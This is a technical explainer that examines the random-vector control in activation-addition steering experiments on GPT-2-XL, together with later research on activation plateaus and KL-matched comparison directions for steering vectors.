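# The random-vector control in activation steering: the GPT-2-XL test and later evidence

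## How activation addition works and what a random vector tests

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. A researcher adds a vector, which is a list of numbers, to the model's internal state, and the text shifts towards some topic or mood. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the simplest versions, activation addition (ActAdd), and developed it on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

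They also ran a control in which they replaced the steering vector with random vectors of the same length. The sampled text changed little, and they concluded that a steering vector's effect comes from its direction. Yet the random vector shifted the model's next-token probabilities more than their "anger" vector did. How much the control can establish depends on what ActAdd does to the model and where a random vector points in a 1,600-dimensional space.

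### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

GPT-2-XL splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Love" is one token; "Hate" is two, "H" and "ate". For each token position the model keeps a vector of 1,600 numbers, the residual stream. The name and the picture behind it come from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At the start this vector encodes little more than the token itself. It then passes through 48 layers, each with an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write a layer in two lines, with h for the residual stream and LN for layer normalisation, a rescaling step explained below:

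h′ = h + ATTN(LN(h))

h_next = h′ + FFN(LN(h′))

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector that a researcher adds before layer 6 is still present after layer 48 as one term in the sum. Only attention moves information between positions, so a change at the second token can affect the next word only through attention.

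### "Love" minus "Hate"

To steer GPT-2-XL toward a kind ending for the prompt "I hate you because", a researcher runs the model on "Love" and again on "Hate", recording the residual stream at every position just before layer 6. "Hate" is one token longer, so the researcher adds a space after "Love" to match. Subtracting the "Hate" recording from the "Love" recording gives one difference vector per position. The first vector is zero because both runs begin with the same start-of-text marker. The other two are the activations at "Love" minus those at "H", and the activations at the space minus those at "ate".

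The researcher multiplies both vectors by a coefficient, here 5, and runs the model on the real prompt. Just before layer 6, the researcher adds the vectors to the residual streams of the first two words, "I" and "hate", and the remaining layers run as usual. GPT-2-XL continued the prompt with "you're a coward" without steering and "you're a wonderful person" with it. Turner and colleagues printed the most compelling of three completions in demonstrations like this one, so the example shows that the effect exists but not how often it occurs.

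The activations of any two short prompts have a great deal in common. Subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" cancels the common part and leaves the contrast between love and hate, along with any other differences between those particular tokens. When blank space was subtracted from "Love" instead (before layer 10, with coefficient 3), the model generated text that called the reader a jerk.

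The user has to search for the layer and coefficient. The team usually tried layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20, and kept the position fixed at the front of the prompt. Adding the vector later in the prompt steered more strongly, but changing the last position reliably broke the syntax.

### The rival explanation

These edits are large. The norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Turner and colleagues compared the norm of "Anger" minus "Calm", taken before layer 20, with the norm of the residual stream at the same position. At coefficient 1 the two were about equal. They used a coefficient of 10 to make the model's output angry, so the vector they added was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream vector it was added to.

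An addition of that size might change the text whatever its direction. In the "Love" example, one of the two added vectors falls on the word "hate". Any vector large enough to mask "hate" might make the continuation less hostile, even if the vector had nothing to do with love.

The control replaces the steering vector with a norm-matched random vector, meaning one rescaled to the same length. Turner and colleagues matched the norms at each position. The control tests whether adding any vector of that length would make the output just as kind. If not, something about the steering vector's direction would have to account for the difference.

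### Measuring the change in the output

One can judge the result by reading the sampled text, or by comparing the probabilities from which the text was drawn. For the probabilities the usual measure is the KL divergence. If P is the unsteered distribution over next tokens and Q the steered one, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all tokens x. It is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they part.

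KL divergence measures how far a steering vector moves the token probabilities, regardless of what the tokens mean. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and, unsteered, gives "awful" a probability of 0.50, "wonderful" 0.25 and "Tuesday" 0.25. If a steering vector swaps the probabilities of "awful" and "wonderful", the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered distributions is 0.50 × ln 2 − 0.25 × ln 2 + 0, or about 0.173. If another vector swaps "awful" and "Tuesday" instead, the divergence is the same, even though the first vector makes the output more positive and the second makes it less coherent.

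KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. With P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.99, 0.01), KL(P‖Q) is about 1.61 and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.64. KL(P‖Q) is larger because Q assigns very low probability to a token that is common under P.

Reading samples can miss changes that the KL divergence detects. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's tokens can become more probable but still be too unlikely to appear noticeably often in samples. The two methods can therefore disagree about an edit without either being wrong.

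### Where a random vector points

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For a steering control, the relevant cosine is between the random vector and a feature direction, which is a direction in the residual stream that represents something such as anger.

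An isotropic random vector is equally likely to point in any direction. The standard way to generate one, which Turner and colleagues followed, is to draw each of the 1,600 entries from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then rescale the vector to the desired norm, which doesn't change its direction.

The typical size of the cosine follows from symmetry. Let r be the random vector scaled to length 1, and s the fixed feature direction, also of length 1. All directions are equally likely for r, so we can rotate the axes to put s along the first one without changing the distribution of the cosine. The cosine is then r₁, the first entry of r. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d entries sum to 1, and each has the same average, so the average of r₁² is 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d. For d = 1,600 that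 is 1/40, or 0.025.

A cosine of ±0.025 corresponds to an angle about 1.4 degrees from a right angle. About 95 per cent of random vectors lie between 87.1 and 92.9 degrees from the chosen direction, and 99 per cent between 86.3 and 93.7. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) proves that such angles concentrate around 90 degrees as the dimension grows. The spread is wider in lower dimensions. For 384 dimensions, *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a typical cosine of 0.051, or about 2.9 degrees from a right angle.

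A random vector of norm R typically has a component of about 0.025R along any one feature direction. A steering vector of the same norm whose cosine with that feature was 0.5 would have a component of 0.5R, twenty times as large. The random vector is a sensible control because it has the same length as the steering vector but is usually almost orthogonal to any one feature direction.

A random vector of length R has a component of only about 0.025R along any one direction, but that can still be large relative to the residual stream. If R is ten times the norm of the residual stream, 0.025R is a quarter of that norm. The vector's full length is spread over 1,600 perpendicular directions at roughly 0.025R each, since 1,600 × 0.025² = 1. A random vector therefore shifts every feature by a small fraction of R, in one direction or the other. Whether many small shifts affect the model is a different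 question from whether one large shift does, and researchers have since tried comparison directions that are not isotropic.

### How far an addition turns the activation

By the same argument, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation it is added to. If a vector is perpendicular to the activation and k times as long, the two vectors and their sum form a right triangle, so the sum is at an angle of arctan k to the activation.

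| Added length ÷ original length | Angle turned | Length of the sum ÷ original length | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 84.3° | 10.05 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 89.4° | 100.00 | 0.01 |

Matching a random vector's norm to a steering vector's does not ensure that both turn the activation by the same angle, because the steering vector need not be perpendicular to the activation. A steering vector as long as the activation turns it by 30 degrees if the angle between them is 60 degrees, and by 60 degrees if that angle is 120 degrees. A random vector of the same length is almost always nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding it turns the activation by about 45 degrees.

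That gap matters if direction carries the meaning, and decent evidence suggests that it does. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in the activations of seven models. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the norm stayed near chance.

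### Layer normalisation and very large coefficients

GPT-2-XL applies layer normalisation to a copy of the residual stream before each attention and feed-forward part, and again before the final prediction. This step subtracts the average of the 1,600 entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that the subtraction projects the vector onto the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1) and the division sets its norm to √d, which is 40 for d = 1,600. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset.

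Normalisation rescales the stream to a standard length before the gain is applied, so adding a vector changes only the direction of the stream at that point. *Angular Steering* (2025) therefore treats vector addition before normalisation as a rotation in the plane that contains the activation and the added vector.

Turner and colleagues estimated that at coefficient 10 the steering vector determines around 90 per cent of the normalised stream, a figure that comes from comparing lengths, ten parts to one. If the vector is perpendicular to the original activation, squared length is arguably the better measure, and it gives 100/101, or 99 per cent. Either way, the original activation is mostly gone at the steered positions. In the perpendicular case, coefficient 10 already turns the activation by 84 degrees, and raising the coefficient to 2,000 adds less than six more, so most of the damage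 that a huge coefficient could do has happened by coefficient 10.

Length still has some influence. Each layer adds its output to the unnormalised stream, and the same output turns a long vector less than a short one. After a very large addition, the later layers can barely change the stream's direction at the steered positions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the vector is added at every position, then as its length grows without limit, the prediction stops depending on the prompt and settles on the tokens that the normalised added vector promotes. The proof does not require the vector to represent a concept, so a random vector would also drive the model to a fixed, though arbitrary, prediction.

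ActAdd adds its vector at only the first few token positions. Later tokens keep their own residual streams, and attention passes them information computed from normalised copies of the earlier streams, which bounds the disturbance that reaches them. The text can therefore stay readable even when the addition is very large. With "Anger" minus "Calm" added before layer 20 at a coefficient of 2,000, GPT-2-XL continued a prompt about a dead dog and a refused raise with "the stress of being denied a job because of it".

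Normalisation does not guarantee such a result. At the same layer, a vector built from two sentences about talking constantly of weddings ruined the text at a coefficient of only 100. The team had no explanation. One plausible reason is that the wedding vector covers most of a short prompt, while the anger vector covers only two positions at the start of a long one.

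## The 2023 random-vector test on GPT-2-XL

Turner and colleagues made their random vector from normally distributed noise, scaled at each position to the norm of "Anger" minus "Calm" at coefficient 1. "Anger" minus "Calm" is the steering vector they used to make GPT-2-XL abusive. They added the random vector before layer 20 while the model processed the prompt "I think you're".

GPT-2-XL splits "Anger" into "Ang" and "er", and "Calm" into "Cal" and "m", so the anger vector covers two positions after the start-of-text marker. In the prompt, these positions hold "I" and "think". The random vector altered the residual stream only at these positions. At this length, it rotates the activation at each by about 45 degrees.

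### What GPT-2-XL wrote

Without an added vector, GPT-2-XL continued the prompt with "right. I'm just not sure how to get there" and then discussed teaching newcomers to program. With the random vector, it wrote "right. I'm just not sure how to make it work" and pointed the reader to a changelog on GitHub. The team called the example representative and reported little qualitative effect "over many runs", without giving a number.

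They then lengthened the random vector to match the norm of the anger vector at coefficient 10. This time they noticed a shift in the text. In one case, GPT-2-XL began referring to Shrek with female pronouns. They judged the completions about as coherent as unsteered ones. They mentioned no increase in hostility, but they didn't measure it.

The anger vector demonstrably works at coefficient 10, which is used in all of the paper's printed examples of angry text. The "no change" finding for the random vector comes from coefficient 1, a tenth of that length, and the paper has no anger-steered completions at coefficient 1 for comparison. The two vectors can be compared like for like only at coefficient 10, where the paper describes the random vector's effect in two sentences and prints no completion. That comparison still favours the team's conclusion, since the anger vector produced insults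 and the random vector produced text with an oddly gendered ogre. But it is much weaker evidence than the headline suggests, and "adding a random vector changes little" does not describe it accurately.

### The probabilities moved more

The team also ran dozens of prompts through the unsteered model, the anger-steered model and the random-steered model. They computed the KL divergence from the unsteered next-token distribution to each of the other two. For most prompts, the random vector produced the larger divergence.

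In this experiment, the random vector barely changed the text sampled from GPT-2-XL, but it changed the output probabilities more than a vector the team had selected for its effect on the output.

Turner and colleagues took this as further support for their view. The anger vector makes the text angrier but changes the probabilities less than the random vector does, so its effects are "more targeted", in their words, and presumably fall mainly on the probabilities relevant to anger.

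A small KL divergence doesn't establish that the vector's effect is targeted, although it may well be. A vector with no effect would have a divergence of zero without being targeted. Showing targeting requires checking which tokens gained and lost probability.

Turner and colleagues added a wedding vector to the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a" and split the KL divergence into the contributions of individual tokens. The token "wedding" contributed 0.781. The next largest contribution was 0.024, from "br", which begins "bridal". This is good evidence of a targeted effect, and they found the same pattern on GPT-J-6B. They reported no such breakdown for the anger vector or the random vector.

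The random vector's larger divergence may have a simpler explanation. The team measured KL(P‖Q) with P as the unsteered distribution, which is large when steering takes probability away from tokens that the unsteered model favours. A vector that merely flattened the distribution could therefore score high. The two vectors may also have turned the activations by different angles, even though their norms were equal.

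The published account of the KL comparison doesn't give the coefficient, and the meaning of the result depends on it. If the team used coefficient 1, they tested the anger vector at a strength where they never showed that it makes text angry, so the comparison doesn't support the argument about targeting. If they used coefficient 10, the argument is stronger, because the two vectors have equal length and the one that makes the text angry changes the probabilities less. But at that coefficient the random vector visibly changed the text, so the KL result can't be combined with the "no change" finding.

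The account also omits the number of random draws. The wording ("an activation tensor", "a random vector") suggests a single draw. If so, running dozens of prompts tests the same vector repeatedly, which is a weak basis for a claim about random vectors in general. Repeating the comparison with fifty draws would have taken little effort.

### How the sampler hides small changes

The completions and the probabilities can be inconsistent, partly because of the sampler. The team used top-p sampling with p = 0.3, which keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their combined probability reaches 0.3, and discards the rest. If the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.3, the sampler always picks it.

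Suppose the unsteered model gives "right" a probability of 0.6, "wrong" 0.3 and "Tuesday" 0.1, and an added vector changes these to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The KL divergence is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.13.

"Tuesday" has become three times as likely, but with top-p at 0.3 the sampler picks "right" both before and after the change, so a person reading the completions sees no difference. If the sampler drew from the full distribution, "right" would fall from 60 to 40 per cent of samples, and "Tuesday" would rise to 30 per cent.

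A low top-p is a hard test for a steering vector, because the vector must change the most probable tokens to have a visible effect. The anger vector passed at coefficient 10. But the same setting is far too lenient for a control meant to detect side effects, because it excludes most of the tokens where a side effect could appear.

The random seed may also have hidden some of the random vector's effect. The team ran all generations on seed 0 and later checked that their qualitative results held on seeds 1 and 2. If the unsteered and random-steered runs used the same sequence of random numbers, two similar distributions would often yield the same token even where several tokens were possible. The two printed completions do match for their first seven words.

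The team fixed the sampling settings before the experiments began. Top-p 0.3 later seemed unusual to them, so they asked an outside researcher, who didn't know their settings, to find the best ones for unsteered GPT-2-XL. The researcher chose a temperature of 0.6 and top-p 0.5. The team reran its qualitative results with these values, and all of them held. This is more reassuring about the steering demonstrations than about the control, because the lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely and top-p 0.5 still discards unlikely ones.

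### Two positions and no anger score

Neither vector was added at the positions from which GPT-2-XL predicted the completion. The first new token depends on the residual stream at the end of "you're", and later tokens depend on streams that didn't exist when the model processed the prompt. The random vector could affect these streams only through attention, in the 28 layers from layer 20 onwards. Once the completion is forty tokens long, only two of the 45 positions are ones where the vector was added.

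The anger vector was under the same restriction, so the comparison between the two is fair in this respect. But the restriction limits the broader claim about robustness. A model might tolerate noise at two early words because later positions use little information from them, yet break down when the same noise is added at every position, where some other steering methods add their vectors.

The team described GPT-2-XL as "resistant" to generic random perturbation in one informal account of the experiment, but as "somewhat resistant" in the paper. The paper's wording is better, given the visible shift at the larger norm and the KL result, though it still applies only to perturbations at the front of the prompt.

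The team also didn't score the random-steered text for anger, but only read it and formed an impression. They tested wedding steering more carefully, generating 200 completions per layer and counting words such as "bride" and "honeymoon". At the best layer, more than 90 per cent of steered completions contained a wedding word, against about 2 per cent of unsteered ones. A similar count of insults under the anger vector, the random vector and no vector would have measured the random vector's effect. Without one, the team could have missed a small rise in hostility under the random vector.

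The team also searched for steering vectors that worked but didn't search random vectors the same way. This probably matters less than it seems, because even the best of a thousand random vectors typically has a cosine of only about 0.08 with any given feature direction. A search of that size wouldn't have found an anger vector by luck.

A bigger worry is that the anger result may not hold beyond GPT-2-XL. On Llama-1-13B, Turner and colleagues added "Anger" minus "Calm" at the same layer and coefficient, and the model continued "I think you're" with "a very lucky person". They listed this as a failed replication and reported no random vector on that model, so the contrast between an effective anger vector and a harmless random one comes from GPT-2-XL alone.

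In a later version of the paper, Turner and colleagues used automatic scores and sampled from the full distribution. They added "love" minus "hate" to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the toxicity of its continuations. On a dataset from /pol/, a 4chan message board, average toxicity fell from 0.323 to 0.305, while perplexity, their measure of disfluency, rose from 19.3 to 48.0. They compared these results with five other methods but not with a random vector. That control would have been most informative in this sort of experiment, because with fluency damaged so badly, a norm-matched random vector might also have lowered toxicity by 0.018.

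### Other vectors of known length

Several companion experiments also tested whether adding any large vector would have the same effect. They used vectors that came from real text, and some of them are more convincing than the random-vector test.

The lower-case vector " anger" minus "calm", with a space before "anger", had little impact at coefficient 10. Its norm is similar to that of the capitalised version, so it didn't fail because it was too short. This is strong evidence against a pure length effect, because the vector comes from the model's own activations on closely related words. The result also shows how unpredictable the method is, since a researcher who had tried only the lower-case pair might have concluded that GPT-2-XL has no anger direction at layer 20.

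The team also tested whether the anger vector simply inserts the words "Anger" and "Calm" into the prompt. They took the difference between the two words' embeddings, which are the vectors the model assigns to tokens before any layer has run, and added it before layer 20 at coefficient 10. The completions were no angrier than unsteered ones. However, the embedding vector differed from the usual steering vector in size as well as direction. It was far smaller, because residual stream vectors are much smaller at the embedding stage than at layer 20, and this may explain why it had no effect.

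The norm of the residual stream increases sharply between layers 0 and 2, so the team next recorded the difference just before layer 2 and added it before layer 20. The completions became angrier, though they switched between insults and "you're a very nice person". The layer-2 vector was still shorter than the usual layer-20 vector, so the team multiplied it by about 2.9 to match the norms. This strengthened the effect, but it remained weaker than that of the layer-20 vector.

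The layer-2 experiment separates the effects of length and direction better than the random vector does. Increasing the length without changing the direction produced more anger, and at the same length the layer-20 direction produced more anger than the layer-2 direction. The layers between 2 and 20 evidently add something useful to the direction. However, the team ran these transplants on the prompt "I think you're a". With "I think you're", the prompt in the random-vector test, neither the embedding vector nor the layer-2 vector had much effect, whereas the ordinary anger vector worked on both prompts.

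The team also built a vector from meaningless text by subtracting the activations for spaces from those for the keyboard-mashing string "fdsajl; fs". They rescaled it to the norm of the anger vector and multiplied it by 1,000. GPT-2-XL stopped following English syntax and produced keyboard-mashing. The vector's direction isn't random, because GPT-2-XL's training data included plenty of garbled text and the model evidently represents such text in some consistent way. The anger vector left the text readable at coefficient 2,000, so direction makes a large difference at extreme lengths here too. The team reported random vectors only at the norms of coefficients 1 and 10, not 1,000.

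### Cutting the wedding vector down

In the last companion experiment, the team kept only the first n of a steering vector's 1,600 entries and set the rest to zero. They used the vector for " wedding" minus a space and added it before layer 6 at coefficient 4. They increased n in steps of a tenth of the entries, used six prompts, and counted wedding words in 100 completions for each combination of n and prompt.

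They had expected this to fail, on the grounds that deleting half the entries should leave a vector pointing in an extremely different direction. It doesn't. Let w be the full vector and w′ the cut one. Every entry of w′ is either equal to the matching entry of w or zero, so the dot product w · w′ is the sum of the squares of the kept entries, which is ‖w′‖². Therefore

cos(w, w′) = ‖w′‖² / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖) = ‖w′‖ / ‖w‖.

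If the squared length of w is spread evenly over its entries, keeping a fraction f of them gives a vector w′ with ‖w′‖² = f‖w‖², and the cosine between w′ and w is √f. The component of w′ along w has length √f × ‖w′‖ = f‖w‖.

| Entries kept | Cosine with the full vector | Angle | Length along the full vector, as a share of its norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,600 | 0.025 | 88.6° | 0.0006 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 71.6° | 0.1 |
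| 50% | 0.71 | 45° | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.84 | 33.2° | 0.7 |
| 100% | 1 | 0° | 1 |

The wedding vector cut to half its entries is still only 45 degrees from the full vector. It would have to be cut to a single entry to be as poorly aligned with the full vector as a typical random vector is. The cut vector's success is therefore not evidence that GPT-2-XL tolerates arbitrary changes of direction.

For five of the six prompts, wedding words appeared only when the team kept at least 60 per cent of the vector's entries, and they became more common, with some noise, as the team kept more. At this coefficient, the effect therefore began at a cosine of about 0.77 with the full vector. Removing entries also shortens the vector, so the threshold doesn't cleanly measure how closely a vector must align with the original to steer the model.

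The sixth prompt, "I went up to my friend and said", behaved differently, producing the most wedding words with 70 per cent of the vector's entries rather than all of them. Turner and colleagues read this as evidence that the wedding feature is concentrated in particular entries. That's possible, and if a few entries hold much of the vector's length, the √f rule fails and the result depends on whether the cut keeps them. A simpler possible explanation is that coefficient 4 is too strong for a prompt that already invites talk of weddings. Keeping 70 per cent of the entries at that coefficient pushes the activation along the wedding direction about as far as the whole vector would at coefficient 2.8. Running the whole vector at 2.8 would help to tell the two explanations apart.

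## Random directions compared with better-matched directions

An isotropic random vector differs from "Anger" minus "Calm" in two ways. It is unrelated to anger, and it doesn't resemble a difference between activations that GPT-2-XL produces when it reads text. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, whereas an isotropic vector spreads its length evenly over all 1,600 dimensions. If the random vector has little effect, either difference could be the reason.

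From 2024, researchers tried to separate the two with comparison directions that look more like real activations. The early experiments used GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream.

### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took activations from the last position of ten-token web texts, just before the second layer. They rotated each activation towards random directions, keeping its norm fixed, and computed the KL divergence between the original and perturbed next-token distributions. The KL divergence barely rose over the first 40 degrees or so, a flat stretch called an activation plateau, and then climbed. Synthetic activations, drawn from a normal distribution, had no such plateau.

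Their proposed explanation is error correction. If a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, the feature directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature adds a small component along many others. Layers that compute with these features would have to suppress those small components. A random vector shifts every feature slightly, so it consists almost entirely of such components. Heimersheim also allowed for a more mundane explanation, that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations unlike its usual ones.

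The 40-degree figure fits the GPT-2-XL control fairly well, since the text barely changed after a turn of about 45 degrees and changed visibly after one of 84 degrees. But the comparison is loose, because the 40-degree figure comes from a much smaller model that was perturbed at the position that makes the prediction.

Other models have plateaus too. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024) moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The output stayed nearly constant, jumped, then stayed nearly constant again. The jump was sharper in larger and longer-trained models. Shinkle and Heimersheim (*Activation plateaus*, 2025) found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large get flatter with each layer between the perturbation and the measurement. Freezing the feed-forward outputs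 removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs had little effect.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, describe real activations as lying in separate basins. Later layers pull a perturbed activation towards one of these basins. On this view, a steering vector works by moving the activation into a different basin. When they moved only the first token of a Llama 3 8B Instruct reply into the refusal basin, the model refused to explain why the sky is blue. This view would explain the texts in the GPT-2-XL experiment if later layers corrected the random addition but the anger vector moved the activation into a different basin. It doesn't explain the random vector's larger effect on the probabilities.

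### Noise against realistic differences

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared isotropic vectors with more realistic ones of the same length. They added vectors with lengths from 0 to 101 before layer 6 of GPT-2-small, at all token positions, across about two million tokens of web text. For scale, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

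One realistic direction was the difference between two real activations chosen at random. Another was the difference between two synthetic activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. Matching the covariance gives the synthetic activations roughly the same spread as real ones in every direction, although they don't correspond to any text.

On average, the synthetic differences raised the KL more than isotropic vectors did. The real differences had almost the same effect as the synthetic ones. Most of the gap between isotropic vectors and real differences therefore came from the covariance, and little came from the meaning of the activations.

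This result overturned part of the earlier work. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards a synthetic one, and they took this as a sign that feature directions are special. But both moves remove part of the original activation. Going a fraction t of the way from x to y gives

x + t(y − x) = (1 − t)x + ty,

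so the move shrinks x as well as adding y. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions containing this subtraction changed the output more than directions without it. Once they left the subtraction out, the advantage of real over synthetic activations nearly vanished. Heimersheim then added a note to the 2024 post saying he was "less confident" in the result about directions. The note doesn't withdraw the plateaus.

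In a separate follow-up, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that the output changed fastest after a move of about 21 units towards a real activation, compared with 26 towards a synthetic one. Their moves also contained the subtraction, so this result doesn't restore support for the claim.

Two years later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found better evidence that meaning matters. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, they built contrastive directions for concepts such as gender and wealth by averaging activation differences over at least 30 prompt pairs. For their strictest control, they averaged 30 differences between randomly paired activations, which keeps the realistic covariance but removes the shared concept.

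They then measured how far they had to turn an activation to leave its plateau, either along one direction or along a mixture of two. They summarised the result as an exponent p. At p = 2, a mixture leaves the plateau as easily as a single direction, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each. Above 2, the mixture needs a larger turn. In Gemma-2-9B, the average p was 2.42 for contrastive directions, 2.05 for the randomly paired differences and 2.03 for isotropic directions. Contrastive directions also had a p above 2 in five other models.

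The effect is real but modest. At p = 2.42, the sine of the plateau-breaking angle is about 6 per cent larger for an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions than for either direction alone (a factor of √2 × 2^(−1/p)). Because p describes pure directions relative to their mixtures, it doesn't measure how strongly a contrastive vector moves the output compared with noise of the same length.

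### The conflict with GPT-2-XL

In GPT-2-XL, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector changed the KL divergence less than isotropic noise of equal norm for most prompts. One would expect the opposite from the GPT-2-small results, because an ActAdd vector is a difference between real activations.

Both teams computed the KL divergence with the unperturbed distribution first, so the formula doesn't explain the discrepancy in their results. The experiments differ in nearly everything else.

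| | Lee and Heimersheim | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2-small, 12 layers | GPT-2-XL, 48 layers |
| Layers left after the addition | 6 | 28 |
| Positions | All | Two, near the start of the prompt |
| Length | 0 to 101 | That of the anger vector, at an unstated coefficient |
| Real difference | Averaged over many unrelated activations | One pair of related words |

Any of these could explain the conflict. The positions seem most likely to have a measurable effect, because attention may pass on some disturbances from two early words more readily than others. The choice of words may also matter. "Anger" and "Calm" are both capitalised words for emotional states, so subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what would remain in the difference between two unrelated activations. The output may be less sensitive to the directions that are left. These explanations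 are untested. Adding isotropic, synthetic-difference and real-difference vectors at the same two positions of GPT-2-XL would be an easy first test.

### Matching by KL instead of norm

Two vectors of equal norm can disturb a model by very different amounts. In their 2026 experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the KL response was up to about 70 times larger for the most responsive direction than for the least responsive. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore gave every direction the same KL budget and let the norms differ.

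They measured the budget, κ, on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour they wanted to steer. It is the average KL divergence between the unsteered and steered next-token distributions over 16 tokens. For each direction v they searched for a coefficient c that brought κ to between 0.09 and 0.11. When the addition is small,

κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the token probabilities respond to a small step in each direction. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a concrete reading for a single token: the KL is about half the variance of the changes in the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities alone and costs nothing.

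Suppose two directions of length 1 have vᵀFv equal to 0.04 and 0.01. At c = 2, their KL values are about 0.08 and 0.02, so at matched norm the first causes four times the disturbance of the second. For both to reach a KL of 0.1, c must be about 2.2 for the first and 4.5 for the second.

The formula also shows what remains to compare once κ is fixed. If s is a score for the behaviour and ∇s its gradient, a small addition changes the score by about c·vᵀ∇s. Solving the first formula for c and substituting gives

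Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv).

At a fixed κ, directions differ only in how much they change the behaviour relative to how much they disturb the model's predictions in general. This is the right comparison for testing whether a vector is specific to a concept. Both formulas hold only for small additions, but Luo and colleagues measured the KL directly, so their matching doesn't depend on the approximation.

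By this standard, the GPT-2-XL control was generous to the random vector, which usually had the larger KL.

### Three families of comparison directions

Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They made the vector by contrastive activation addition (CAA), a successor of ActAdd that averages activation differences over many prompt pairs, and added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B to every token after the prompt. The score was the logit of the non-sycophantic answer minus the logit of the sycophantic one. The vector raised this score by an average of 4.23 over 128 questions.

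They compared the steering vector with 960 other directions, 320 from each of three families. The first family is isotropic noise, the same kind that Turner and colleagues used. The second consists of random combinations of the top eight principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. They made the third by taking the activation differences that are averaged to produce the steering vector, randomly flipping their signs, and averaging them again. This preserves every part of the construction except the consistent labelling of which answer is sycophantic.

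| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws that beat the vector | Standard deviation of cosine with the vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The steering vector's effect was clearly larger than that of any isotropic draw, the highest of which was 2.78. But the isotropic draws averaged 1.12, or 26.5 per cent of the vector's effect, which is a lot for directions almost perpendicular to it.

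That average implies that disturbing Qwen3-14B by this amount tends to raise the score. Lucky alignment can't explain it, because an isotropic vector and its reverse are equally likely, so any effect that changes sign with the vector cancels out over many draws. A plausible reason for the rise is that noise flattens the model's preferences, which would raise the score on questions where the model initially favours the sycophantic answer.

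Nearly all of this steering vector's effect depends on its sign. The vector changed the score by +4.23, and reversing it changed the score by −3.90. The part of the effect that flips with the vector is (4.23 + 3.90)/2, or about 4.07, and the part that doesn't is (4.23 − 3.90)/2, or about 0.17. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a quarter of the effect is generic.

The family with random signs has a different problem: many of its members are close copies of the steering vector. If the original differences mostly point the same way, adding them with random signs gives a vector that still lies near the same line, pointing forwards or backwards. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

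A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where dᵢ are the individual differences, u is the steering direction scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more pairs doesn't fix the problem. Here A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

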